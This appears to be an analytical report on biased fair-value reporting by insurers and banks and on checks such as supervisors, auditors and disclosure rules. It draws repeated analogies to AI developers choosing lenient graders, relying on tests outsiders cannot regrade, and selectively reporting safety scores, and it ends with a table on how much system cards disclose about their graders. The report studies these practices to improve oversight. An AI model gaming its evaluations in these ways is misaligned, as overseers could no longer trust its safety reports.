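*Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering* (Sen and Sharma, 2020) examined how 350 US life insurance groups valued 19,259 corporate bonds during the 2008 financial crisis. For 38% of the bonds, at least one insurer used its own model instead of a market price or an outside quote.

A bond's credit spread is the extra yield it offers over a government bond of the same maturity, and it rises when the bond's price falls. In 2008, reported spreads rose by 7.3 percentage points for bonds with outside prices, but by only 5.1 points for bonds that insurers valued with models. The 2.2-point gap is worth about $8 per $100 of face value. In other years the two groups had similar spreads.

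Some of the gap may reflect differences between the bonds. Among bonds from the same issuer, the gap was only 0.4 points. Sen and Sharma think insurers had less freedom when another bond from the same company had a market price, but the companies in the two groups may also have differed in ways that ratings don't capture.

Comparing insurers that owned the same bond avoids this problem, because those that had paid more for it had more to gain from a high estimate. In 2008, when one insurer had bought a bond at a spread 1 point lower than another, its model's estimate of the current spread was also about 0.3 points lower. Outside prices showed no such link. An insurer with a permanently optimistic model would show the link every year, but it was statistically clear only in 2008 and 2009. The estimates for 2005 to 2007 were about half as large and very imprecise, so permanent optimism may explain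 part of the result.

Sen and Sharma estimate that accurate values would have reduced the insurers' regulatory capital by $9 billion to $18 billion on top of the $42 billion fall they reported. The lower figure covers only bonds for which another insurer had an outside price. The higher one also includes bonds that every holder valued with a model, on the assumption that their prices fell as much as those of traded bonds with similar ratings and maturities. When several outside prices were available, Sen and Sharma used the lowest, because insurers tend to look for the highest quote. Using the lowest price could make the estimates too high.

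Each insurer's home state supervises it. The average state had about one financial examiner or analyst for every four insurers, ranging from one for every two in the best-staffed states to one for every fourteen in the worst-staffed. Sen and Sharma measured misreporting in 43 states by how much less spreads on model-valued bonds rose in 2008 than spreads on other bonds. They did this separately for bonds with a single owner and for bonds that several insurers in the state owned, where the supervisor could compare the insurers' values.

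The table shows how misreporting differed in a state with one standard deviation more supervision. Misreporting is also in standard deviations.

| Supervision per insurer | Bonds with several owners in the state | Bonds with one owner in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners and analysts | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| Extra examinations | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Budget | −0.18 | −0.06 |

More supervision was associated with less misreporting only where supervisors had a reference price. But well-staffed states may differ from others in ways the study did not control for, and only the result for examiners and analysts was significant at the 5% level. Even for that result, the difference between the two columns could be due to chance, since it is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.17 if the two estimates are independent.

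The number of owners also mattered in another comparison of bonds that some insurers valued with models and others with outside prices. When a bond had only two owners, the insurer using a model reported a spread 1.5 points lower than the one using an outside price. The gap was 0.7 points for bonds with fewer than five owners and practically zero across all bonds.

Supervisors who had a reference price did not necessarily use it. Insurers' model values for the same bond varied about 70% as much within a single state as they did nationwide, so many supervisors received conflicting values.

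Supervision may also make firms more cautious, though a cautious value can still be wrong. Syracuse University's *The Effect of External Monitoring on Conservative Financial Reporting* (2022) describes research that links outside monitoring to more conservative accounts at property and casualty insurers.

### Why insurers bought bonds that were harder to check

If supervisors can challenge a bond's value only by comparing it with another, an insurer has a reason to own bonds that nobody else can price. Suppose it buys an entire $20 million issue from a private company. No other insurer reports a value for the bond, and dealers have little reason to quote a price because nobody trades it. The reporting rules then allow the insurer to use its own model, and the supervisor has nothing to compare the result with. The insurer may not need this freedom in good years, but in a crisis it could use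 it to avoid a write-down.

In 2008, 46% of the corporate bonds in Sen and Sharma's sample had only one insurer among their owners. Bonds with one or two insurers as owners traded about seven times a month, compared with 64 times for the rest.

Insurers that relied heavily on models held 40% of their corporate bonds in opaque categories, such as private placements and bonds from private companies, compared with 18% for insurers that rarely used models. An insurer that owns opaque bonds for any reason needs a model to value them, so this difference alone does not show that insurers bought them for the freedom to value them.

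Sen and Sharma studied a 2008 rule change. Until then, insurers got most of their bond values from the Securities Valuation Office, part of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint organisation. The office collected prices from trades, dealers and insurers' own models. From 2008, insurers no longer had to go through it. Over the next few years, opaque bonds' share of total assets rose by 2.3 percentage points more at insurers that used models heavily than at those that used them lightly.

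The financial crisis began at about the same time, so heavy users may have wanted only the higher yields on opaque bonds. But they also began to buy larger shares of individual small issues. An insurer that wanted only yield could have reduced its risk by spreading its money over many such issues. The larger shares therefore make it more plausible that some insurers wanted to be a bond's main owner.

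AI developers could respond to outside checks in a similar way. If outsiders could regrade the transcripts from only some of a developer's safety tests, the developer would have a reason to rely more on the tests they couldn't regrade.

### Outside prices that the insurer selects

Hanley and colleagues found more inflation in insurers' own estimates than in third-party values, which suggests that outside pricing may reduce the bias. However, several third parties may price the same bond, and the insurer chooses which one to use. *Third-Party Source Switches* (Koo, Sivaramakrishnan and Zhao, 2023) studied life insurers that changed their pricing source.

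An earlier draft, *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?*, covers 631,928 yearly observations of securities at 655 insurers from 2014 to 2017. Insurers had changed the pricing source in 12.4% of them. A typical security had about seven outside sources, and the highest and lowest values differed by an average of 2.2% of face value.

An insurer may switch sources honestly, for example because it notices that its source is out of line with the others. But an honest insurer should correct values that are too low as readily as values that are too high. In the draft, which measures errors against the consensus value, insurers corrected low values more readily. Securities valued below the consensus were 11.1 percentage points more likely than those at the consensus to get a new source that raised their value, while those valued above it were only 8.4 points more likely to get one that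 lowered it.

The corrections also differed in size. The table rescales the draft's estimates so that the average undervalued security starts 10 cents below the consensus.

| Starting error | Average change after a correcting switch | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents too low | 24 cents up | 14 cents too high |
| 17 cents too high | 20 cents down | 3 cents too low |

Downward corrections brought values close to the consensus, but upward corrections replaced an undervaluation with a larger overvaluation. That overvaluation was greater at insurers with little capital.

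Upward switches also helped insurers avoid write-downs. Securities worth less than their book value were about 0.7 percentage points more likely than others to be written down in the same year or the next, a large difference given that only 0.6% of all securities were. After an upward switch, the difference was no longer statistically detectable. Downward switches did not make write-downs more likely, perhaps because insurers avoided switching down when a write-down would have followed.

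Upward switches led to less overvaluation at insurers with a Big 4 auditor (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) and at those with outside investment managers. State financial examinations made no detectable difference. But insurers choose their own auditors and managers, so a cautious insurer may both hire a large auditor and avoid inflated prices. The result for examinations is also uncertain, because only about a tenth of the yearly observations of insurers included one.

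Auditors seem to have recognised the risk. They charged about 55% ($88,000) more at insurers whose share of assets with upward switches was one standard deviation larger. Fees were higher when the old value had already been at or above the consensus, but not when the switch corrected an undervaluation. A higher fee compensates the auditor for extra work or risk without correcting the value.

In its summary of the published paper, Rice Business argues that more auditing and transparency around price sources could curb manipulation. In their filings, insurers disclose the source they chose but not the prices they rejected.

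### Private credit ratings

Insurance regulators also rely on outside measurements of risk. They convert a credit rating into a capital charge, and insurers have no say in the conversion. But some bonds have a private letter rating, which the rating agency shows only to the issuer or a small group of investors. Regulators treat it the same as a public rating when they set capital charges. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that privately rated bonds grew from about 5% of US life insurers' bond holdings at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024.

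Privately rated bonds have higher capital charges than other bonds on average, because their issuers tend to be riskier. Gschossmann and colleagues therefore compared bonds from the same issuer in the same year, and found that the charge was 1.9 percentage points lower for the privately rated bonds after controlling for features such as maturity and collateral. If a $100 million bond required $3 million of capital with a public rating, a similar bond with a private rating would require about $1.1 million.

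The lower charge would be justified if the privately rated bonds were safer, but their yields suggest that they were not. Among bonds with the same rating, those rated privately yielded 0.95 percentage points more, about the usual gap between the lowest investment-grade category and the one below it. Among bonds from the same issuer, yields did not differ significantly. Investors therefore seem to have considered a company's bonds about equally risky, even though the privately rated ones had better ratings. However, investors also demand extra yield for bonds that are hard to sell. If privately rated bonds were harder to sell, equal yields could mean that they were somewhat safer. Gschossmann and colleagues controlled for whether a bond was a private placement, which removes part of this problem.

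A 2021 reform gave insurers more reason to seek favourable ratings. Regulators replaced six risk categories with twenty so that capital charges would follow ratings more closely. AAA and A− bonds had both carried a charge of 0.39%. Under the new rules, the charge fell to 0.16% for AAA bonds and rose to 1.02% for A− bonds.

Insurers whose existing bonds faced larger increases then bought more privately rated bonds. An increase one standard deviation larger was associated with an extra 0.77 percentage points in the share of privately rated bonds in an insurer's portfolio, about half the average share before the reform. The shift was strongest at insurers with little spare capital. The reform also appeared to make the affected portfolios safer, but correcting for inflated private ratings removed about half of this improvement. This fits Colliard's prediction that measurements become more optimistic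 when capital requirements react more strongly to them.

The Securities Valuation Office has its own analysts, but it normally accepts a rating from an approved agency without reviewing the bond. An NAIC study from June 2024, which the organisation later withdrew, found that private ratings differed more from the office's own assessments when they came from smaller agencies. Since 2022, insurers have had to submit a report explaining the agency's reasoning. If the report is missing, the office must assess the bond itself, or the insurer must place it in a category for very risky bonds. Regulators first enforced this requirement at the end of 2024, when the study's data end, so its effect is still unclear.

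### What auditors check

An auditor can check a firm's valuation by reviewing the model behind it or by comparing it with the auditor's own estimate. Hogan and colleagues report that Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous concluded in 2015 that auditors rely too much on management's process and do too little independent analysis.

The difference matters when the error is in an assumption. In the earlier example of a fund's private company, assuming growth of 4% instead of 3% raised the value from $142.9 million to $166.7 million. An auditor who checks only the formula will find nothing wrong. One who independently expects growth of 3% will get the lower value and ask the fund to explain the higher one. Similarly, a reviewer who reruns a developer's lenient grader on the same transcripts will get roughly the same score, while a reviewer who uses a separate grader may get a lower one.

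A separate estimate takes more work, and the auditor may lack the information to make one. Hogan and colleagues cite field studies in which outside pricing firms could not or would not explain the data behind their models.

Auditors can also compare valuations with outside prices but miss significant differences because they look at the portfolio total. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, described such a case in its report on a 2011 inspection of KPMG. The firm had obtained outside prices for a client's securities but set its threshold for further testing at the level of the whole portfolio, so it did not identify significant differences for individual securities. In Hogan and colleagues' data, 34.6% of the holdings were more than 5% away from the consensus value.

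Hogan and colleagues also tested whether expert auditors did better. They counted Big 4 firms and the firms with the most insurance clients in a local market as experts. Both groups had smaller errors when the warning sign concerned a single security, such as a value the insurer had estimated itself. Their errors were no smaller when the warning sign was an inflated portfolio the year before or bias in the insurer's reserves for future claims. To use those signs, an auditor has to connect information from different years or different parts of the accounts.

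Local experts even made larger errors when the claims reserves were biased. Hogan and colleagues suggest that the experts may have focused on the reserves and paid less attention to the investments.

Auditing standards also require auditors to compare a client's past estimates with what happened later. Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright's *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny* showed how this comparison can mislead, using an experiment in which 63 senior auditors reviewed a Level 3 investment at a fictional client. Half learned that the client's values for earlier, unrelated investments had needed no material corrections, and the other half learned that those values had needed material corrections.

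The client offered three other companies as benchmarks to support its discount rate. The third had the most aggressive rate, which favoured the client's valuation. The experiment varied this company's similarity to the investment, making it low for some auditors and very low for others. Ten audit partners who saw the same kind of information about past estimates before the experiment all said it would not change their view of the benchmarks.

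The senior auditors planned less scrutiny for the client with the good record, as the standards intend. But they also rated the same aggressive benchmarks as more reasonable and chose a discount rate closer to the client's. Auditors whose client had a good record rated the two versions of the third company similarly, whereas those who knew of past errors rated the less similar version lower.

The size of these effects is uncertain because each of the four groups had about 16 auditors. Some extra trust in an accurate client may be sensible, but an accurate record on other investments does not make a poorly matched company a better benchmark for this one. Similarly, a grader's good record on an older AI model does not make its grades of a newer model reliable, especially since Li found that graders accepted more failed fixes from more capable agents.

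### Who hires the auditor

A company usually pays its own auditor and can replace it. *Are auditors rewarded for low audit quality?* (Ege and Stuber, 2022) tested whether this arrangement rewards leniency. It used insurers' disclosures to identify cases in which an auditor had plausibly let a client turn a loss into a profit by adjusting its estimates. Audit offices with more such cases later gained market share.

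The gain came mainly because existing clients that had not manipulated their results were more likely to stay. They may have wanted a lenient auditor in case they had a bad year, or they may have stayed for other reasons, such as lower fees or a good working relationship. Ege and Stuber found similar results for banks, and across industries when they measured leniency by how often auditors warned that a company might fail.

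Companies may also change auditors to get approval for doubtful estimates. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018) found that companies made more and larger discretionary changes to their estimates after switching auditors, and that these changes increased reported income. The timing is consistent with companies looking for a compliant auditor, although a new auditor could also approve changes that the previous one had wrongly rejected.

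*The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* found that when other firms bid for a client, the current auditor's work improved, as measured by how often the client later had to correct its accounts. Auditors facing competition may still be lenient about estimates, because a generous estimate may never come to light, whereas a public correction can damage their reputation. Ege and Stuber likewise conclude that leniency may benefit auditors when managers value discretion and auditors can avoid publicised failures.

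A forced change of auditor is more informative than a voluntary one, because the client did not choose when to switch. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 forced all its clients to find a new auditor. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, found that misstatements at these companies were discovered faster than at comparable companies that kept the same auditor. The new auditors may have noticed errors that Andersen had missed or tolerated. They probably also examined Andersen's former clients with unusual suspicion, so an ordinary change of auditor might have less effect.

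*Financial Statements Insurance*, a theoretical paper by Dontoh, Ronen and Sarath, describes a scheme in which companies buy insurance against losses that misleading accounts cause their shareholders. If the insurer selects and pays the auditor, the auditor works for a party that loses money when the accounts are wrong. The paper analyses how this could remove the auditor's conflict of interest but does not test the idea on real audits.

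### Separation and fixed limits

Another remedy is to separate the person who estimates a value from the staff who gain when it is high. From May 2009, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of US home loans, required lenders to keep loan staff from choosing the appraiser. These staff often earn a commission when a loan goes ahead, and a low appraisal can stop the loan. If a lender offers 80% of a home's appraised value, an appraisal of $285,000 instead of $300,000 reduces the loan by $12,000.

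The rule changed who chose the appraiser, but appraisers still knew the price the buyer and seller had agreed on, which could influence their estimate. The rule also took effect in May 2009, during a housing slump, so lower appraisals afterward would not show that it worked unless they fell further than appraisals for similar loans the rule didn't cover.

Regulators can also limit how much a firm gains from a favourable measurement. Under the Basel rules agreed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models cannot report total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the amount under the standard approach. At the German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, the median default estimate required €5.19 of capital for a €100 unsecured loan, when the correct amount would have been €5.85 to €6.09. The standard approach required €8. If the floor had applied to this loan alone, the bank would have needed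 72.5% of that, or €5.80, which is close to the correct amount.

A floor works even if no supervisor can prove that a model is biased. But it applies to a bank's total, so a bank above the floor still gains from lower estimates. It also applies whether or not the estimates are right, so a bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold more capital than its risks justify.

Regulators sometimes run the model themselves. Chaudhary (2026), in *Regulator Model-Implied Beliefs*, compared the forecasts behind US life insurers' regulatory requirements with the insurers' own expectations and found that they differed. An insurer cannot bias a forecast it does not control, but the regulator's forecast may also be wrong, and the same error then affects every insurer.

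### Which features mattered

Independent evidence has the best support for reducing the bias, though mostly from comparisons that leave other explanations possible. Supervisors and expert auditors did better when they could compare a security with others or see a warning sign in its own record than when they had to judge a value without a benchmark or piece together clues from across the accounts.

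Using outside valuations did not prevent bias when the firm could choose who supplied them. Insurers still obtained favourable values and ratings from pricing services and rating agencies, even though these are separate companies. The effect of who pays the checker is less clear, because none of these studies compared auditors paid by the client with auditors paid by someone else.

The power to impose a number has the least direct evidence, but the other two features may achieve little without it. Auditors charged more for suspicious price switches, but the inflated values still appeared in the filings. Similarly, an outside evaluator with a separate grader, full access to the transcripts and no funding from the developer could find that an AI model's safety score is too high and still be unable to change what the system card reports.

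## Whether disclosure rules reduced the bias

Disclosure rules require a firm to publish enough information for readers to judge its valuation, but they don't directly change the valuation. They could still reduce bias, because managers may avoid a generous assumption if they expect readers to notice it, and readers who do notice one can discount the value.

### From totals to assumptions

Before SFAS 157, readers of US accounts could see how much a firm held at fair value but not how it had arrived at the figures. The standard required firms to disclose a total for each level and, for Level 3 only, the year's gains and losses, purchases, sales and transfers. Filip and colleagues describe a study by Magnan, Menini and Parbonetti in which analysts forecast US banks' earnings more accurately once the banks published their levels. However, analysts disagreed more about banks that had a larger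 share of Level 3 securities.

Readers can't tell from a total what growth rate or discount rate was used to calculate it, so later rules required firms to publish more about their methods and assumptions. The FASB, the US standard setter, issued the US rules after SFAS 157 as Accounting Standards Updates (ASUs).

| Rule | Applies from | What firms had to add or could drop |
|---|---|---|
| SFAS 157 (US) | Financial years beginning after mid-November 2007 | Totals by level, and changes in Level 3 |
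| ASU 2010-06 (US) | 2010 | A finer breakdown of assets, more on transfers between levels, and a description of methods and inputs |
| ASU 2011-04 (US) | 2012 | Figures for unobservable inputs, the valuation process, and a description of how changes in inputs would affect the value |
| IFRS 13 (international) | 2013 | Much the same, plus figures for the effect of alternative assumptions |
| ASU 2018-13 (US) | Financial years beginning after 15 December 2019 | The range and weighted average of each important unobservable input; no more description of the valuation process |

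CohnReznick's *FASB Issues Significant Changes to the Disclosure Requirements for Fair Value Measurement* lists the requirements that the last update removed.

A fund that owns stakes in many private companies might publish these invented but typical figures:

| Assets | Fair value | Method | Unobservable input | Range (weighted average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | $500 million | Discounted cash flow | Discount rate | 9%–12% (10%) |
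| | | | Long-term growth rate | 2%–4% (3.5%) |

With the earlier formula, a company with these average inputs is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.035), or about 15.4 times next year's cash flow. A reader who considers 3% growth more realistic gets a multiple of 14.3, which reduces the portfolio's value by about $36 million. If last year's accounts gave an average growth rate of 3%, the reader also learns that roughly $36 million of this year's value comes from a more optimistic assumption. The calculation is approximate because it treats the portfolio as a single company, and it can't show that 3.5% is wrong. But the reader can ask why similar funds use 3%.

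The ranges would be nearly useless without the averages. They allow any multiple from 10 to 20, so the same cash flows could support values that differ by a factor of two.

Under IFRS 13, the firm has to calculate the effect of alternative assumptions itself, which helps when its model is too complex for readers to rebuild. But the firm also decides which alternatives are reasonable. The fund reports a possible fall of $36 million if it reduces the growth rate by half a point, or $67 million if it reduces the rate by a full point.

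### Banks near their capital targets

Robinson and colleagues tested whether banks inflated Level 3 values to reach a capital target, and whether they did so less once they had to disclose more. They collected Level 3 data by hand from the reports of 266 US bank holding companies up to December 2010.

Banks don't publish their capital targets, so Robinson and colleagues estimated a target Tier 1 ratio for each bank from a published model. They didn't use the regulatory minimum because banks usually hold much more capital than that, and the average ratio in this sample was 10.8%. Even a bank well above the minimum had reasons to want more capital during the crisis, because new capital was expensive and strong banks could buy failed competitors with government assistance, often at a large profit. The estimated targets are imprecise, so the group with a strong incentive includes banks just below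 and just above the target.

Banks near their targets reported higher unrealised gains, or smaller unrealised losses, on Level 3 assets. Investors also discounted these banks' Level 3 assets more than those of other banks. The difference in reported gains shrank under the expanded disclosure rules. Robinson and colleagues consider this a sign that the rules may have made fair values more reliable.

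The timing makes it hard to attribute the result to the disclosure rules. The sample ends five months before the FASB issued ASU 2011-04, so the requirement to publish figures for unobservable inputs can't explain it. ASU 2010-06 might, but the sample covers at most a year under that rule, and the US recession had ended in June 2009, so the recovery could also explain the result.

Comparing banks near their targets with other banks removes changes that affected both groups equally. But the crisis had given banks near their targets a particular reason to inflate values, because raising capital any other way would have been expensive. That reason weakened as markets recovered, so the gap between the groups could have shrunk without any new rule. Still, the pressure had not disappeared by 2010. US regulators closed 322 banks from 2008 through 2010, about half of them in 2010. The comparison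 is therefore better evidence that banks inflated values near a target than that disclosure stopped them.

Capital may not have been the only motive. Valencia (2011), one of the three researchers, found signs in an earlier dissertation, *Opportunistic behavior using Level 3 fair-values under SFAS 157*, that banks chose Level 3 estimates so they could report a profit, and a higher one than in the previous quarter. Such profits are easier to earn in a recovery, so banks then also have less need for generous estimates.

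### A rule change after the crisis

Liao, Ott and colleagues (2022), in *Level 3 Fair Value Measurement and Systemic Risk*, studied ASU 2011-04 using data from 263 US bank holding companies between 2010 and 2013, all after the recession. The rule did not change disclosures for Level 2 assets, so those assets could serve as a comparison group.

The test uses later write-downs to detect overvaluation. A bank that overvalues its assets will eventually have to write them down, so large Level 3 holdings today should predict write-downs later. Suppose that before the rule, each extra $100 of Level 3 assets was associated with $2.00 of later write-downs, and each extra $100 of Level 2 assets with $1.00. After the rule, the figures were $1.00 and $0.80. The amount fell by $1.00 for Level 3 and by $0.20 for Level 2, so the estimated effect of the rule would be the difference, $0.80.

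Liao and colleagues found that before the rule, Level 3 assets predicted later write-downs of investment securities more strongly than Level 2 assets did, and that the rule weakened the link more for Level 3. They found the same when they looked only at derivatives or only at asset-backed securities without a government-linked guarantee, so a change in the mix of assets is a poor explanation.

The improvement came mainly from banks that published clear figures for their inputs. This suggests that what banks disclosed mattered, not just the existence of a rule. But banks decided how clearly to report, and a bank with careful valuers may both publish better figures and record losses sooner. Liao and colleagues say that neither of these additional checks is perfect. A weaker link could also mean that banks delayed write-downs even longer, although the results held when Liao and colleagues extended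 the data to 2019.

This is the best evidence here that disclosure reduced bias. Sung (2016), in *Level 3 Fair Value Disclosures and Crash Risk*, found that extreme falls in US banks' share prices became less frequent after the 2010 and 2011 updates, especially for banks with Level 3 estimates. That result seems to support the same conclusion but adds little, because those banks probably also had the most to gain from calmer markets.

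### Managers who seek a second valuation

An experiment can vary the disclosure rule while holding economic conditions constant. Salzsieder (2016), in *Fair Value Opinion Shopping*, tested whether managers would seek a more favourable opinion from another outside valuer. Managers were likely to do so when they did not have to tell the board or the auditor. Having to disclose it deterred them when the manager appeared to benefit, but not when shareholders did.

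Disclosure may deter people mainly from conduct they would be embarrassed to explain. A manager would want to hide having raised a valuation to earn a bonus, but may feel able to defend raising it to keep the company within its loan covenants. Many of the incentives in the earlier studies were of this more defensible kind, such as meeting a capital requirement or avoiding a covenant violation. A developer's staff might similarly see a better safety score as good for the company and its customers, and then having to disclose how they chose the grader might not discourage them.

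The article grew out of Salzsieder's (2010) dissertation of the same name, which also tested how boards and auditors respond. Requiring the board's approval for a second opinion was an effective control. Yet boards were more likely to approve a request when the manager disclosed that it was opinion shopping. The disclosure may have made the request seem honest, even though its purpose was to get a more favourable number.

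Auditors were more sceptical. When they knew that a firm had obtained several opinions, they planned more audit work and considered the second valuer's opinion less reliable. The effect of disclosure therefore depended on who received it. Auditors have a professional duty to question a valuation, whereas a board may share the manager's hope for a high one.

These experiments measure decisions in hypothetical situations, where nobody loses a job or a bonus. They support the idea that disclosure can deter shopping, but can't show how much it would change real valuations.

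### What investors pay for a dollar of Level 3 assets

Goh, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Market pricing of banks' fair value assets reported under SFAS 157*, estimated how much an extra dollar of assets at each level added to a US bank's stock-market value. The last column is the difference between their Level 1 and Level 3 estimates.

| Year | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
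| 2008 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.79 | $0.17 |
| 2009 | $1.07 | $0.96 | $0.85 | $0.22 |
| 2010 | $1.04 | $1.00 | $0.88 | $0.16 |
| 2011 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.88 | $0.12 |

In an earlier study, Song, Thomas and Yi estimated that a Level 3 dollar was worth 68 cents in the first three quarters of 2008, compared with about 97 cents for a Level 1 or Level 2 dollar.

By 2011, the price difference between Level 3 and the other levels was no longer statistically significant. Disclosure probably doesn't explain most of this change. Two-thirds of the increase in the Level 3 price came between 2008 and 2009, before either update, and the 2011 update did not yet apply to any of these annual reports. After 2009, the gap with Level 1 narrowed mainly because the Level 1 price fell. Goh and colleagues attribute the smaller discount largely to calmer markets.

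Investors may also apply a discount because they expect honest errors or worry that the bank couldn't sell the assets quickly, so a discount doesn't prove that they suspect bias. If they feared inflated values, they should have paid less for Level 3 assets at banks reporting large Level 3 gains, but Goh and colleagues found no such effect. This seems to contradict the extra discount that Robinson and colleagues found, but both results can be right if banks reported most gains honestly and investors suspected only those with a clear reason to inflate values.

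Evidence on corporate governance is also mixed. Song and colleagues found a smaller discount at banks with stronger governance, which would make sense if investors trusted those banks' managers more. But Tama-Sweet and Zhang, as summarised by Filip and colleagues, found that investors relied less on Level 3 values at well-governed banks. Filip and colleagues also cite research on closed-end investment funds in which Level 3 values predicted future cash flows better than Level 1 and 2 values did, so discounting them would have been a mistake.

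Even when investors are right to discount Level 3 values, the discount does little to discourage managers from inflating them. In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, the bias is proportional to β, the increase in the share price per unit of reported value. With the 2008 estimates as β, a manager who cares about the share price would inflate a Level 3 value by only 18% less than if investors priced it like a Level 1 value.

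Firms can win back some trust by explaining how they produce their values. *Voluntary fair value disclosures beyond SFAS 157's three-level estimates* (Chung, Goh and colleagues, 2017) found that some firms voluntarily described their controls or their use of independent outside prices. Investors paid more for these firms' Level 3 assets and treated them as less risky. Firms with the most opaque estimates were the most likely to publish such descriptions. Firms with good controls had more to describe, so the higher prices may reflect the controls rather than the disclosure, and investors' trust does not show that the values were accurate.

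### Avoiding the label

A firm that expects investors to discount Level 3 assets can respond by valuing them more carefully or by having fewer assets labelled Level 3. In *The effects of SFAS 157 disclosures on investment decisions*, Iselin and Nicoletti (2017) compared public and private US banks between 2006 and 2009. They focused on mortgage-backed securities without a guarantee from a government-linked agency, the assets most likely to be in Level 3. Relative to private banks, public banks changed their portfolios so that a smaller percentage of these securities fell under SFAS 157's disclosure requirements.

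The private banks help rule out the crisis as the cause, because they faced the same falling mortgage market but had fewer outside investors reading their accounts. Public banks might still have reacted differently to the crisis, so Iselin and Nicoletti ran further tests for this. According to Filip and colleagues, these tests make it less likely that the study measured only the effect of the crisis.

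Banks can reduce disclosure by selling securities or reclassifying them. A bank that sells a security no longer has the asset or any discretion over its valuation. If the bank instead keeps the security but moves it to a category that it does not carry at fair value, it still bears the risk, and readers learn less about it. In both cases the reported share of Level 3 assets falls, but the bank's remaining estimates are no more accurate.

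### Gaps in the published figures

Many firms published less than the rules seemed to require. Deloitte's *Financial Services Industry Spotlight* examined 30 US filings made after ASU 2011-04. Some gave a range for an unobservable input, some a weighted average, some both and some neither. The FASB's 2018 update explicitly required public companies to give both the range and the weighted average.

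Many of the 30 firms also left out inputs under an exemption for figures that third parties had developed. A firm could therefore collect several outside prices, use the highest and publish no inputs. Most of the firms said the new rule had no material effect on their finances. This suggests that they had not changed their valuations, although a firm that had stopped inflating them would be unlikely to say so.

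The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, found similar gaps in *Macroprudential implications of financial instruments in Levels 2 and 3* (2020). It scored the 2018 annual reports of 22 European banks on eight kinds of disclosure. The 11 largest and most interconnected banks did well. Among the others, six of the seven with the highest share of Level 3 assets gave no figures for their unobservable inputs. Banks also often didn't show how different assumptions would change their valuations. Accounting rules exempt immaterial amounts, which may excuse some of these omissions, but disclosure was still worst at the banks whose fair values depended most on their own assumptions.

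The Level 2 or Level 3 label can also be wrong or debatable. In a 2014 review by the European Central Bank, only 72% of banks using international accounting standards had a clear policy on what counts as a Level 3 input. Banks also have a reason to prefer Level 2. If a bank sells a client a contract for $105 that its model values at $100, it can record the $5 profit immediately only if a quoted price or purely observable inputs support the $100 value. Rules that require more detail only for Level 3 give banks another reason to prefer Level 2. Some insurers had already labelled inflated values Level 2.

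Readers sometimes understand a number but can't act on it. Despite the extra discount that Robinson and colleagues found, an inflated gain still improved a bank's capital ratio, because the ratio counts reported values in full. The published inputs help a supervisor only if it has the authority and staff to challenge them.

### Disclosures that reveal a choice

To detect favourable drift, a reader needs to know what other values the firm could have reported. Suppose five outside sources price an insurer's bond at $94.60, $95.20, $95.50, $95.90 and $96.80 per $100 of face value, and the insurer reports the highest price. The spread of $2.20 matches the average that Koo and colleagues found among insurers' outside sources.

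| What the insurer discloses | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| The value and its level | Nothing about the choice |
| The inputs behind the price | Whether they look generous compared with those for similar bonds |
| The source | Whether this source tends to be high, if other holders' values are public |
| A change from last year's source, with both prices | The switch raised the value by $1.30, if the old source's price was $95.50 |
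| All five prices | The insurer used the highest, $1.30 above the middle one |

If the insurer made similar choices across $1 billion of bonds, its portfolio would be worth about $13 million less at the middle prices.

The evidence most directly supports disclosing inputs, since the improvement after ASU 2011-04 came mainly from banks with clear figures. The evidence for naming sources is weaker. Investors valued descriptions of outside pricing, but insurers still switched to favourable sources even though their filings already named the sources they used.

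Reporting each change of source would make such switches easier to spot. Auditors in Salzsieder's experiment did more work when they learned of a second opinion, and outside the experiment, auditors charged more after suspicious switches. But a firm that has always used the most generous source has no change to report.

Only a list of rejected alternatives would reveal that firm's choice. It would also let readers correct for the selection effect described earlier, in which a developer reports the lowest of ten graders' readings. No study here tested a rule requiring such a list on real firms, so the case for it rests on Salzsieder's experiments and on arithmetic. A firm could evade the rule by asking several valuers for informal indications and then requesting a written opinion only from the most generous one. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every value the firm sought, including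 informal indications.

Any of these disclosures is more useful to readers if firms publish values item by item. Curtis and Raney, whose work Filip and colleagues summarise, studied US investment companies that lend to and own stakes in private firms. In 21% of 593 matched investments, one company updated its value while another left its own unchanged, and in 11% the two moved their values in opposite directions. The companies were also slower to record decreases than increases. A single total for all Level 3 assets would have hidden these differences.

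## What AI developers disclose about their graders and who checks them

US accounting rules require firms to publish the range and average of the assumptions behind their Level 3 values. No comparable rule covers the graders that produce AI safety scores, so each developer decides how much to disclose about its graders.

### Graders in the autumn system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that the new model matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's tests of safe responses. The table lists four of these results alongside Anthropic's harmless response rate for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. "Not stated" means that OpenAI does not give the information in the section that reports the result.

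| Result | What counts as a good response | Grader | Agreement with human labels | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: single harmful requests | Does not help with the harm | Anthropic's own models, with some human review | Not in the executive summary | Scores differ from earlier cards after "routine evaluation updates" |
| OpenAI: challenging conversations | Breaks no OpenAI safety policy | Not stated | Not stated | New figures; older cards not comparable |
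| OpenAI: users under 18 | Follows the stricter rules for teenagers | Not stated | Not stated | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI: requests with images | "Classified as safe" | Not stated | Not stated | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI: jailbreaks over several turns | Gives no meaningful help with the harm | Not stated | Not stated | Compared with earlier models |

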